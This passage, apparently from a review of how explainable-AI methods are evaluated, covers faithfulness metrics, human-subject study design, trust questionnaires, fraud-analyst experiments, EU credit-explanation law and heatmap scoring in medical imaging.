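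Other metrics with "faithfulness" in their name measure things less closely tied to the model's reasoning. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses LExT. One part of this metric generates five questions from an explanation and prompts the model to judge whether the explanation contains the answers, so an invented justification could get full marks if it were detailed enough. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), which studies models compressed to save memory, uses CC-SHAP, which assesses self-consistency, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong about itself.

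*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that no existing test suits self-explanations. A model writes its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, without access to a record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers worse, so the test may alter the behaviour it is meant to examine. This is a good reason not to treat a self-explanation as a report of the model's inner workings. Such explanations still help predict behaviour, as Mayne and colleagues found, and some users may need nothing more.

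The metrics have also become training targets. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* rewards a model for mentioning an inserted word if and only if the word changed the decision. A higher Phi-CCT score after such training could mean that the model explains its decisions more faithfully in general, or only that it has learned to handle inserted words. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to score the trained model with a metric not used in its training, such as the one based on prediction.

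## What tests with people measure

Researchers test AI explanations with people, such as loan officers looking for mistaken rejections, but they measure very different outcomes. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed experiments published up to about May 2022. Studies with similar goals measured effects differently, and Ma concluded that the field "lacks a unified evaluation system".

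### The outcomes and what each leaves open

| Outcome | What the researchers record | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rated usefulness or satisfaction | Whether the officer agrees that the explanation was useful or satisfying | Whether decisions improved |
| Rated trust | Whether the officer agrees that the model is reliable | Whether the model deserves the trust |
| Predicting the model's output | How often the officer guesses what the model will decide | Whether the officer notices when the model is wrong |
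| Accuracy of the final decision | How often the officer decides correctly | Whether the explanation helped, or only the model's advice |
| Time | Minutes per decision | Whether the officer understood faster or skipped the explanation |
| Over-reliance | How often the officer follows wrong advice | Whether the officer also rejects good advice |

Ratings of qualities such as trust and satisfaction may not be separate measurements. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 people two explanations of why a system had judged a product review to be real or fake: a text written by a language model, and the review itself with the influential words highlighted. Participants compared the two on six qualities. Their answers on satisfaction, trust, understandability, decision support and persuasiveness correlated with one another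 at 0.87 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Mental effort correlated with these five at only 0.21 to 0.35.

People who liked an explanation apparently rated it highly on everything. Reported gains in satisfaction, trust and understandability may therefore be one effect counted three times. This study also measured "decision support" by participants' ratings, not by how many fake reviews they spotted.

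### When ratings and simplified tasks mislead

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration that these outcomes can conflict. Participants judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, gave one of two kinds of explanation, either four similar meals with known fat content or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

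In the simplified task, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. In the real task, a different group made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's advice and explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| More trusted explanation | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredient list (65%) |
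| Accuracy when the AI erred: similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred: ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the two tasks, and in the real task they preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains this. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when making a decision they can skip it and accept the advice. The participants were online workers judging the fat in meals, so the numbers may not apply to loan officers or doctors. The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

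Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested satisfaction more directly by giving some people explanations with no useful content. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim their Social Security pension. During practice, one group received useful explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group received empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group received none. All three groups then took a test without help.

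The average error on the test was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Satisfaction with the AI differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale between the two groups given explanations. Measuring only satisfaction would therefore have made the empty explanations look as good as the useful ones.

The evidence that useful explanations beat no explanation is weaker. The difference in error could be due to chance, although the group given useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. The researchers also wrote the explanations, so the experiment doesn't test SHAP or any other explanation method. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, found the same pattern with chess puzzles. Useful explanations raised scores, but survey ratings did not differ significantly.

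In the pension experiment, people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section, with a correlation of −0.39 between error and satisfaction. But participants saw their errors after every answer, so they may have been rating their own success rather than the section.

Other tests have also found that people's ratings and their performance can differ. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people checked whether software had aligned medical images correctly. Explanations raised their ratings of trust and helpfulness, but their accuracy was 68% with explanations and 71% with the AI's advice alone. AIhub reports that fraud analysts made no better decisions with LIME or SHAP than without them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) concerns messages from an AI partner in a joint task, not explanations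 of a model, but its 210 participants made their best decisions in the conditions they rated least smooth.

Preference and performance sometimes match. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants preferred explanations in words to maps of important features, and also performed better with them. But individuals did not perform best with the type they each preferred. Preference ratings are still worth collecting, since people may ignore a tool they dislike.

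Because tests with people are slow and expensive, some researchers now have a language model read the explanation and predict the output of the model being explained. This moves the prediction task even further from real use. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can make its predictions without using the explanation. If it can work out the answer from the question alone, researchers can learn little about the explanation from a high score, and nothing about whether a person would understand it.

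### Three definitions of over-reliance

Studies that measure behaviour instead of opinion are also hard to compare, because researchers define the behaviour differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They found three competing definitions. Ten studies used the first, ten used the second, and two used the third.

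Suppose a loan officer makes a first decision on each of 40 applications, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. The advice is always wrong. Her first decision is right on 30 applications, but she switches to the wrong answer on 12 of them. On the other 10, her first decision is wrong and matches the AI's advice, so she keeps it.

- The traditional definition counts every final decision that matches wrong advice. Her over-reliance is 22 out of 40, or 55%.
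- The "appropriateness" definition considers only the cases in which she first disagreed with the AI. She gave in on 12 out of 30, or 40%.
- The "dominance" definition calls the 12 switches "detrimental over-reliance" and the 10 shared mistakes "detrimental reliance". It also has a category of "beneficial over-reliance", for people who drop a wrong answer and take correct advice.

Two papers could therefore report 55% and 40% for identical behaviour. Under the third definition, a rise in over-reliance could even be good news.

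The second and third definitions require participants to make a first decision before they see the AI's advice. Most of the 22 studies collected one, but four included a test that showed the advice from the start. Asking for a first decision can also change the outcome. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people performed best when they had to commit to a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. A study with this step may find less over-reliance than one without it, even if the explanations are the same.

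### Design choices that break a comparison

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. Laypeople have less knowledge for questioning an explanation and less to lose from a mistake, so their results poorly predict what a credit analyst would do. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of building one.

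Participants may not read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) hid an attention test inside an explanation, and 87% of the people who saw it failed. In all of those cases the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice, which gave them little reason to read on. A result of "no effect" can therefore mean that the explanation was unhelpful or that few people read it.

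The measured benefit of explainable AI depends on the control group. In the real task of Buçinca and colleagues, people were right 46% of the time without any AI, 68% with the AI's advice and 74% with advice and explanations. From the same data, one paper could report a gain of 28 percentage points for "explainable AI" and another a gain of 6 points for the explanations. Only the 6-point gain measures what the explanations added. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, slightly more often than the people with explanations. An empty explanation, as in the pension experiment, is a stricter control because it separates the effect of the content from the effect of seeing any explanation.

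**Same or separate participants.** Everyone who received explanations in the meal experiment saw both types, while each person in the pension experiment was in only one group. Seeing both types makes differences easier to notice, and the study needs fewer people because it can compare each person's responses to the two types. But what people learn from the first explanation can affect how they use the second. People who saw only empty explanations had nothing better to compare them with, which may be one reason they were satisfied.

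Naveed and colleagues collected 996 sets of ratings, six from each of their 166 participants, but their significance tests treated them as 996 independent observations. Ratings from one person tend to be alike, so the reported margins of error are probably too narrow.

**How often the model is right.** When the AI in the meal experiment was right, people were right 78% of the time with similar meals and 81% with ingredient lists. When it was wrong, the figures were 63% and 48%. If people behaved the same way with a better or worse AI, their overall accuracy would be:

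| The AI is right | With similar meals | With ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 70.5% | 64.5% |
| 75% of the time | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| 95% of the time | 77.3% | 79.4% |

The option that performs better changes when the AI is correct about 83% of the time. The 3-point gap for correct advice could be due to chance, so the exact crossover point means little. The calculation still shows why a study should report people's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice.

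People's behaviour may also depend on how accurate they think the model is. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) gave two groups the same model and explanations, but told one group that the model's accuracy was high and the other that it was low. The group told it was low performed better, possibly because they examined the explanations more critically. The researchers had considered training one good model and one bad one, but the two models' explanations differed so much that a comparison would have mixed the effect of accuracy with the effect of the explanations.

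### Eight experts out of ten

Studies with experts are often small. Suppose ten radiologists compare two explanations and eight prefer the new one. The paper reports that 80% of experts prefer it, but another ten radiologists might have split differently. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true shares that fit the result reasonably well. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

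(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, this gives:

(0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384 = 0.49 to 0.94

The share of all such radiologists who prefer the new explanation could be anywhere from 49% to 94%, so the study doesn't quite establish that most of them do. If a second study found that five out of ten preferred it, the two results would not contradict each other. If 80 out of 100 radiologists had preferred it, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

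In the meal research, Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, the opposite of the online result. The team suspects that talking made people think harder about the explanations. That is plausible, but the confidence interval for 8 out of 11 runs from 43% to 90%, so this small study is weak evidence for the idea.

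The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which experts were sampled. It doesn't account for bias from choosing experts who know the researchers or who all work in one hospital. Even a precise measurement of which explanations experts prefer doesn't show that those explanations improve diagnosis.

### Questionnaires for trust and satisfaction

Trust results, for example, depend on how the statements are worded and scored. The meal experiment measured trust as agreement with one statement on a five-point scale. The most common questionnaire in research on people and AI has 12 statements, seven about trust and five about distrust. It was designed in 2000 for automation in general, with distrust treated as the opposite of trust.

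Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched videos of reliable and unreliable chatbots and self-driving cars. The answers fitted two separate scales, trust and distrust, much better than one. (The negative wording of the distrust statements could explain part of this, as the team acknowledges.)

Some researchers score trust and distrust separately, and others combine them into one score. For the reliable chatbot, the trust statements averaged 4.57 out of 7 and the distrust statements 2.31. A team using separate scores would report trust as 4.57. A team using a combined score would reverse the distrust answers, turning 2.31 into 5.69, and average all 12 statements to get 5.04. A combined score also hides the difference between a person with no strong feelings and one with mixed feelings. Someone who scores 2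 on both scales gets a combined 3.7, and someone who scores 6 on both gets 4.3, so both appear moderately trusting.

Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately and checking in each new study that the questionnaire works as expected. Its statements were written about automation, so researchers have to adapt them for AI, and any change of wording can alter what the questionnaire measures. The team cites an estimate that such changes appear in more than half of publications, and notes that researchers rarely test the new version. Questionnaires written for a single study are even harder to compare.

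Studies have also changed Hoffman and colleagues' scale for satisfaction with explanations. The original has eight statements and five answer options, and Hoffman and colleagues tested it with experts and in pilot studies. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reworded the statements, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used its own version. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) has seven statements nearly identical to Hoffman's, with seven answer options, but credits them to Nauta and colleagues' list of twelve properties. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports dropping the fifth statement, about the tool working quickly, but no such statement appears in the other three versions. An average score of 4 may therefore not mean the same thing in different studies.

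Newer questionnaires have been tested more thoroughly. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) presents 18 statements for judging a whole exchange with a system that explains itself, such as a conversation with several questions. Thirteen experts helped choose the statements, and 238 people then used them to rate either a well-designed exchange or a deliberately poor one. The well-designed exchanges averaged 71 out of 90 and the poor ones 58. When 35 people answered again four weeks later, their scores correlated at 0.76 with their first ones.

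The questionnaire can therefore distinguish good explanations from bad ones when the difference in quality is large. The tests covered only two applications, advice on university courses and decisions on welfare claims, and did not compare the scores with those of existing scales. The statements are meant to cover learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement, but people's answers mostly reflected a single overall judgement, so small differences between the four scores probably mean little.

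Other scales address narrower questions. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) presents a 27-item scale that separates trust based on judgement from trust based on feeling. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), tested on 1,440 people, measures whether users understand the columns in a table of data, which is worth checking before showing them SHAP scores for those columns. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, by Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, presents scales that measure how transparent a technology seems to its users.

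Readers can compare ratings from two studies that use the same validated questionnaire, unaltered, but those ratings are not evidence that people made better decisions.

### How many studies test with people at all

The largest count comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers in the Scopus database with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The team removed 16 that were off topic, read the other 237 and found that 128 reported a study with people.

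Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the whole collection and 54% of the papers on topic. The 0.7% is a minimum, because the team checked for human studies only in papers whose title or abstract had "human" or "user" almost directly before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "user study" or "participants". The abstracts of the meal and pension experiments contain no matching phrase, so the search would have missed both. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%, but they did not check a sample of the remaining 18,001 papers to see how many studies the search missed.

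The 54% figure, by contrast, is far too high for the field as a whole, because it covers only papers that had already mentioned something like a user test.

Suh and colleagues also cite two small surveys. Miller and colleagues looked at papers from a 2017 workshop, and Wells and Bednarz looked at explainable reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Together with the figure from Nauta and colleagues, the results range from zero to more than half:

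| Survey | Papers counted | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, all papers | 18,254 with explainability terms in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues, on topic | 237 that also had a phrase about human testing | 54% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced an explanation method, 2014–2020 | About 20% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement learning | 32% |
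| Miller and colleagues | 23 from one workshop | 0% |

These shares don't show a trend, because each survey calculated its share from a different set of papers. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that proposed a method, whose authors have a particular reason to test it. The 18,254 papers include some that only apply SHAP to a new dataset, as well as theoretical work that may need no participants. The surveys also looked for tests in different ways, and searching abstracts finds fewer tests than reading full papers.

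The number of tests doesn't measure their quality. Some of the 128 studies asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones that had logical flaws or bad grammar. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number, so readers can't calculate a proper margin of error for any of these sixteen.

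## Studies in business and finance

Most explainable-AI research in finance concerns credit, fraud and market forecasts. Readers of the explanations range from rejected customers to banking supervisors, and few studies test whether the explanations help any of them.

### Who reads the explanations

A loan officer needs to judge whether a credit model's reasons are plausible so she can decide when to overrule it. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) notes that a rejected customer can use an explanation to decide whether to take legal action, or to find out what would improve her score. A banking supervisor looks for patterns across many customers that may point to discrimination. A fraud analyst, who spends about a minute on each transaction, needs to know which details to check. A process manager, who oversees work such as insurance claims, wants to know which step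 is causing delays.

Even experts disagree about how much to explain. *A comprehensive review on financial explainable AI* (Yeo, Van Der Heever and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Kuiper and colleagues asked banks and supervisory authorities which types of information they considered necessary. The supervisors wanted every type, while the banks wanted only some. An explanation that satisfies bank staff may therefore not satisfy a supervisor.

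*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes banks experimenting with language models that turn SHAP scores into prose for call-centre staff and compliance officers. This prose can be plausible without being faithful to the credit model, so a study that tests only the SHAP scores does not evaluate the explanations staff read.

### What the reviews counted

Yeo and colleagues reviewed finance as a whole, as did Mohsin and Nasim (2025), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*. Lyu and Wu (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Business and Economics*, covered a wider area, while *Performance, Fairness, and Explainability in AI-Based Credit Scoring* (2026) covers only consumer credit. Two reviews deal with fraud: one by Ofori, Brown-Acquaye and colleagues (2026), *Explainable AI in Insider Financial Fraud Detection Models*, and a preprint, *Methodological Challenges in Explainable AI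 for Fraud Detection*. They chose their papers very differently:

| Review | Papers | How the reviewers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues | 68 | Keyword search, plus an extra search for counterfactuals because few had turned up |
| Mohsin and Nasim | 30 | From 6,086 search results, dropping papers with fewer than 50 citations |
| Lyu and Wu | 579 | From 8,878 records in three databases |
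| *Performance, Fairness, and Explainability in AI-Based Credit Scoring* | 43 | From 436 records, leaving out fraud, insurance and company loans; one person did the screening |
| Ofori and colleagues | 107 | From 575 records, keeping only studies with real or simulated data |
| *Methodological Challenges in Explainable AI for Fraud Detection* | 49 | Peer-reviewed articles on fraud |

These rules affect the findings. A minimum of 50 citations favours older papers and popular methods. Mohsin and Nasim report that attention (weights inside a neural network that indicate which inputs it used), feature importance and SHAP were the most common methods, but all three were among the method names they also used as search terms. Because Yeo and colleagues ran an extra search, their sample can't show how common counterfactuals are.

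Some totals are also doubtful. Lyu and Wu assessed 2,753 full texts and excluded 2,324, which leaves 429 studies, not 579. Ofori and colleagues report 10 studies for random forests in their text, but the yearly figures in their table add up to 23.

The reviews agree more on which methods are most common. Ofori and colleagues found SHAP in 34 of the 107 studies they reviewed, attention in 16 and LIME in 15. Yeo and colleagues found that feature attribution was the largest group and many papers used SHAP. In credit scoring, researchers usually add SHAP or LIME to a finished black-box model.

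Researchers who add explanations to black-box models assume that those models are worth using instead of interpretable ones. The credit-scoring review cites one study in which a combined neural network and XGBoost model was 96% accurate, 4 percentage points more than logistic regression, which needs no separate explanation. In another, XGBoost and random forests beat logistic regression by only about 1% on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. A third estimated that using an interpretable model lowered annual return on investment by 0.14–0.21%. The review concludes that researchers more often assume a trade-off between accuracy and explainability than measure one.

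Few studies evaluate the explanations. *Methodological Challenges in Explainable AI for Fraud Detection* reports that over 80% of its 49 articles used the model's predictive performance as a stand-in for the quality of its explanations. Yeo and colleagues found the same in the "vast majority" of the papers they reviewed. In the sample of Ofori and colleagues, the most common measures were accuracy (48 studies) and ROC-AUC (45), the chance that the model ranks a random fraud above a random honest transaction. Neither measure evaluates explanations, since both would stay the same if a researcher replaced every SHAP score with a random number.

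The exceptions evaluate explanations in such different ways that a reader can't rank any of these studies against another. Yeo and colleagues mention papers that used expert opinion, ethical goals for finance, or calculations of fidelity and stability. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025), a study of bond defaults, found no standard measure, so it introduces its own. It calculates how closely the results of LIME and SHAP correlate and treats a high correlation as a sign that the model is interpretable, although agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either is right.

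Because fraud is rare, researchers often resample their training data to raise the share of fraud cases. The fraud preprint concludes that this makes explanations less faithful. Two studies that apply SHAP to the same transactions may therefore differ because only one of them resampled.

### Forecasting how a business case will end

Predictive process monitoring forecasts the outcome of a case that is still running, such as whether an insurer will settle a claim on time. The model learns from an event log, a record of the steps in past cases. The search terms of the general finance reviews don't include predictive process monitoring, but studies of it were the largest group in Welsch and Kowalczyk's sample.

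Besides the usual problems of fidelity and stability, explanations in this area are hard to compare because researchers can encode the same process in different ways. Suppose a claim has been received, checked, returned for missing documents and checked again, and the model puts the risk of a late settlement at 70%. To use SHAP, researchers first have to turn the steps into columns. One team might count how often each step occurred, so that SHAP gives a score to "two checks". Another might record the steps by position and get a score for "third step: returned". The two explanations have no features in common, so a measure such as the proportion of top features that match would be zero even if both were faithful.

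Deletion is awkward too, because no average step can replace "returned for missing documents". Removing the step leaves two checks in a row, which may never happen at this insurer. The fidelity score also depends on when the researchers ask for a forecast, because there may be dozens of columns to explain after ten steps but little after one. Two studies are easier to compare if both report fidelity separately for early and late forecasts.

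None of this shows whether the explanation helps the process manager, or whether returning fewer claims would speed up settlement.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Two experiments tested explanations on a real task, with the same three professional fraud analysts in both. An online retailer's model gives each transaction a risk score. The system approves transactions with low scores and declines those with high ones, and analysts review the uncertain cases.

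In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had the analysts approve or decline 1,300 of these uncertain transactions, selected so that half were fraudulent. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the data, such as the shipping address and payment history. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the last 900, they saw the data, the score and an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees), with 300 transactions for each method. Each explanation listed the six most important of 111 features, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if away from it.

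The analysts were right 62% of the time with data alone but only 51% with the score, about the same as if they had approved everything. With both the score and explanations, they were right 57–60% of the time, but the gain over the score alone could be due to chance. They were faster with the score, with or without explanations, than with data alone.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, a team that included Jesus, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work:

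- The share of fraud was 15%, the actual rate among reviewed transactions.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The team counted these decisions as correct but added ten minutes to the time.
- Two new conditions showed fake explanations, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
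- Each of the seven conditions had 500 transactions.
- The main measure of correctness was money, not accuracy.

The money measure, "percent dollar regret", is the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. The team estimated that blocking an honest $100 purchase costs the retailer $80 in present and future sales, and that missing a $100 fraud costs $300. Each honest $100 purchase that goes through is worth $400, because the customer may return. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000. If she misses 8 frauds and blocks 10 honest purchases, her accuracy is 82% and she loses $3,200, or 9.4% of the possible revenue. If she misses 5 and blocks 13, her accuracy is still 82%, but she loses $2,540, or 7.5%.

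Here are the results of both experiments:

| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: time | 2022: accuracy | 2022: time | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
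| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

In the second experiment, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue, and analysts were significantly slower with SHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones.

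Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the design, but they changed several things at once. The effect of one change, the share of fraud, can be estimated from the published error rates. If the analysts in the first experiment had made the same kinds of error at the same rates with 15% fraud, they would have been right about 77% of the time with data alone, 72% with the score and 78–80% with explanations. The lead that data alone had in that experiment therefore depended on the artificial 50% fraud rate, which gave more weight to catching fraud.

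The fraud rate doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may do worse when half the cases are fraudulent. Chance is another possibility, since the first experiment had only 200 transactions in each of the two conditions and the drop was significant only at the 10% level.

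Changing the measure also changed the conclusion about how much the score helped. In the second experiment, the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points but reduced lost revenue by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. It helped analysts block fewer honest purchases, but it did not help them catch more fraud, and missed fraud is the costlier mistake. Accuracy is also a poor guide when fraud is rare. Approving every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

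The times in the two experiments are not comparable because only the second includes the ten-minute penalty. The penalty adds about 35 seconds to the average time with data alone, when analysts passed on 5.9% of transactions, and about 13 seconds with the score, when they passed on 2.2%. It therefore accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. The team had estimated the length of the penalty after talking to the analysts.

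Ratings of LIME also differed between the two experiments. In the first, analysts were least likely to agree that LIME helped them decide faster. In the second, analysts gave LIME the best ratings for confidence and the quality of the information. They were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with the score alone, although LIME had the highest loss of revenue in the table.

Both experiments have limits besides their measures. Three analysts can't represent the profession, although no others were available for this work. The conditions ran in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. Some analysts said in interviews that they double-checked the explanations, which they might not have had time to do at work. The model's predictions were uncertain for every transaction, so explanations might be more useful in clearer cases. The second experiment is still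 the better guide for this retailer, because its fraud rate, options and costs were close to the real ones.

### What the law asks of a credit explanation

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian consumer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of a poor credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. She later received a very good score, but the company cited trade secrets and would not clearly explain the earlier one. The Court held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles her to the relevant information about the procedure and principles that led to the result. This information must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and trade secrecy is not an absolute defence.

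Bauer and colleagues think the Court meant a local, counterfactual explanation, which shows a person what would have led to a different score. They also describe two other EU laws that cover such decisions. The Consumer Credit Directive gives applicants a right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks, and lets them ask for a review. Article 86 of the AI Act concerns the role of an AI system in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The law thus concerns the whole decision, while a fidelity metric covers only the model.

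An explanation can therefore serve the applicant well and still score poorly. The rejected loan applicant, for example, had an estimated default risk of 65%, against an average of 20%. Her debt accounted for 25 of the 45 extra percentage points, and three other features accounted for the rest. Suppose the model adds up such points, and the bank rejects anyone at 50% or more. The bank tells her that it would have approved her with €4,000 less debt, and describes in plain words how it reached the decision.

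A researcher who scores this as an explanation that names only debt would get the following results:

| Explanation names | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 65 − 45 = 20 points | 65 − 40 = 25 points |
| All four features | 65 − 65 = 0 points | 65 − 20 = 45 points |

The bank's explanation scores worse on both metrics, and its account of the procedure adds nothing to its score. But the applicant can learn from it what she could change, which she cannot learn from the list of four features. It might still not satisfy a court, especially under the Directive, which requires more detail than the GDPR.

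Conversely, if the model had 200 columns, a table of 200 SHAP scores could get full marks on both metrics, but few customers would find it concise or intelligible. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* cites another compliance concern, which is that SHAP scores can vary between runs, so a customer who asked twice might get different reasons.

A fidelity metric also can't detect a mistake in the customer's records. If the bank has entered €14,000 of debt instead of €4,000, an explanation that attributes the decision to her debt can still be faithful to the model. She can contest the decision only if the explanation shows the figure the bank used.

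## Studies in healthcare

Most of the models that finance researchers explain use tabular data. Medical models also use scans and signals such as electrocardiograms, so their explanations take more forms, and researchers score them with metrics that have little in common. Researchers have also run dozens of tests with medical professionals, but most are small and few isolate the effect of the explanation.

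### How the type of data shapes the metric

Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 studies of software that advises clinicians. The choice of explanation method largely followed the data:

| Data | Usual explanation | How researchers can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | A heatmap, often from Grad-CAM | Overlap with the area a doctor marked |
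| Records, such as age and test results | SHAP or LIME scores for named columns | Fidelity to the model's output |
| Signals, such as heart or brain traces | Attention weights that highlight stretches of time | Whether decisions stay consistent when the signal changes slightly |

The metric for signals is a proposal by Abbas and colleagues, not an established practice.

Even a single property, such as plausibility, needs a different metric for each type of data. According to *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a plausible explanation of a pneumonia scan highlights the part of the lungs where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. A plausible explanation of a heart-disease prediction from records might list high blood pressure and cholesterol as important factors. One team could score plausibility as a share of pixels and another as a share of known risk factors, so two scores of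 0.7 would not be comparable.

### Heatmaps against radiologists' marks

Researchers can compare a heatmap with a radiologist's outline of a nodule on the same scan. The simplest metric, called the hit rate or pointing game, checks whether the hottest point of the heatmap lies inside the outline. Another, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area the heatmap and outline share by the total area they cover. To calculate IoU, researchers must decide which pixels count as highlighted. *TALON*, a study of lymph nodes on breast scans, keeps roughly the hottest 20% of pixels.

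For the nodule, that would be 2,000 pixels. If they include all 500 pixels of the nodule, the heatmap scores a hit, but its IoU is only 500 / 2,000 = 0.25, the highest possible for this nodule with that cut-off. With a cut-off of 5%, a perfect heatmap would have an IoU of 1.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) used the hit rate to test Grad-CAM on two chest X-ray models. On 520 findings from Stanford, the hottest point fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121, a conventional image network, and 38.1% for ViT-B/16, a transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the outline 88.8% of the time. The results for all marked findings also varied by hospital:

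| Source of the X-rays | Radiologists' marks | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center, US | 191 boxes | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Stanford Hospital, US | 827 outlines | 54.1% | 36.8% |
| Two hospitals in Vietnam | Boxes for 1,243 findings | 32.7% | 22.4% |

Besides coming from different hospitals, the rows differ in how the findings were marked and in the type of finding, and both affect the scores. A box is easier to hit than a tight outline because it usually includes some healthy tissue around the finding. DenseNet-121 scored 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the NIH, but an enlarged heart fills much of the X-ray, so even a poor heatmap could often hit it.

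*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tests a predicted box by moving a copy of it to another position and scoring the copy. The copy's score is not evidence that the heatmap found anything. The same control can be applied to radiologists, and their result depends on whose marks are treated as correct.

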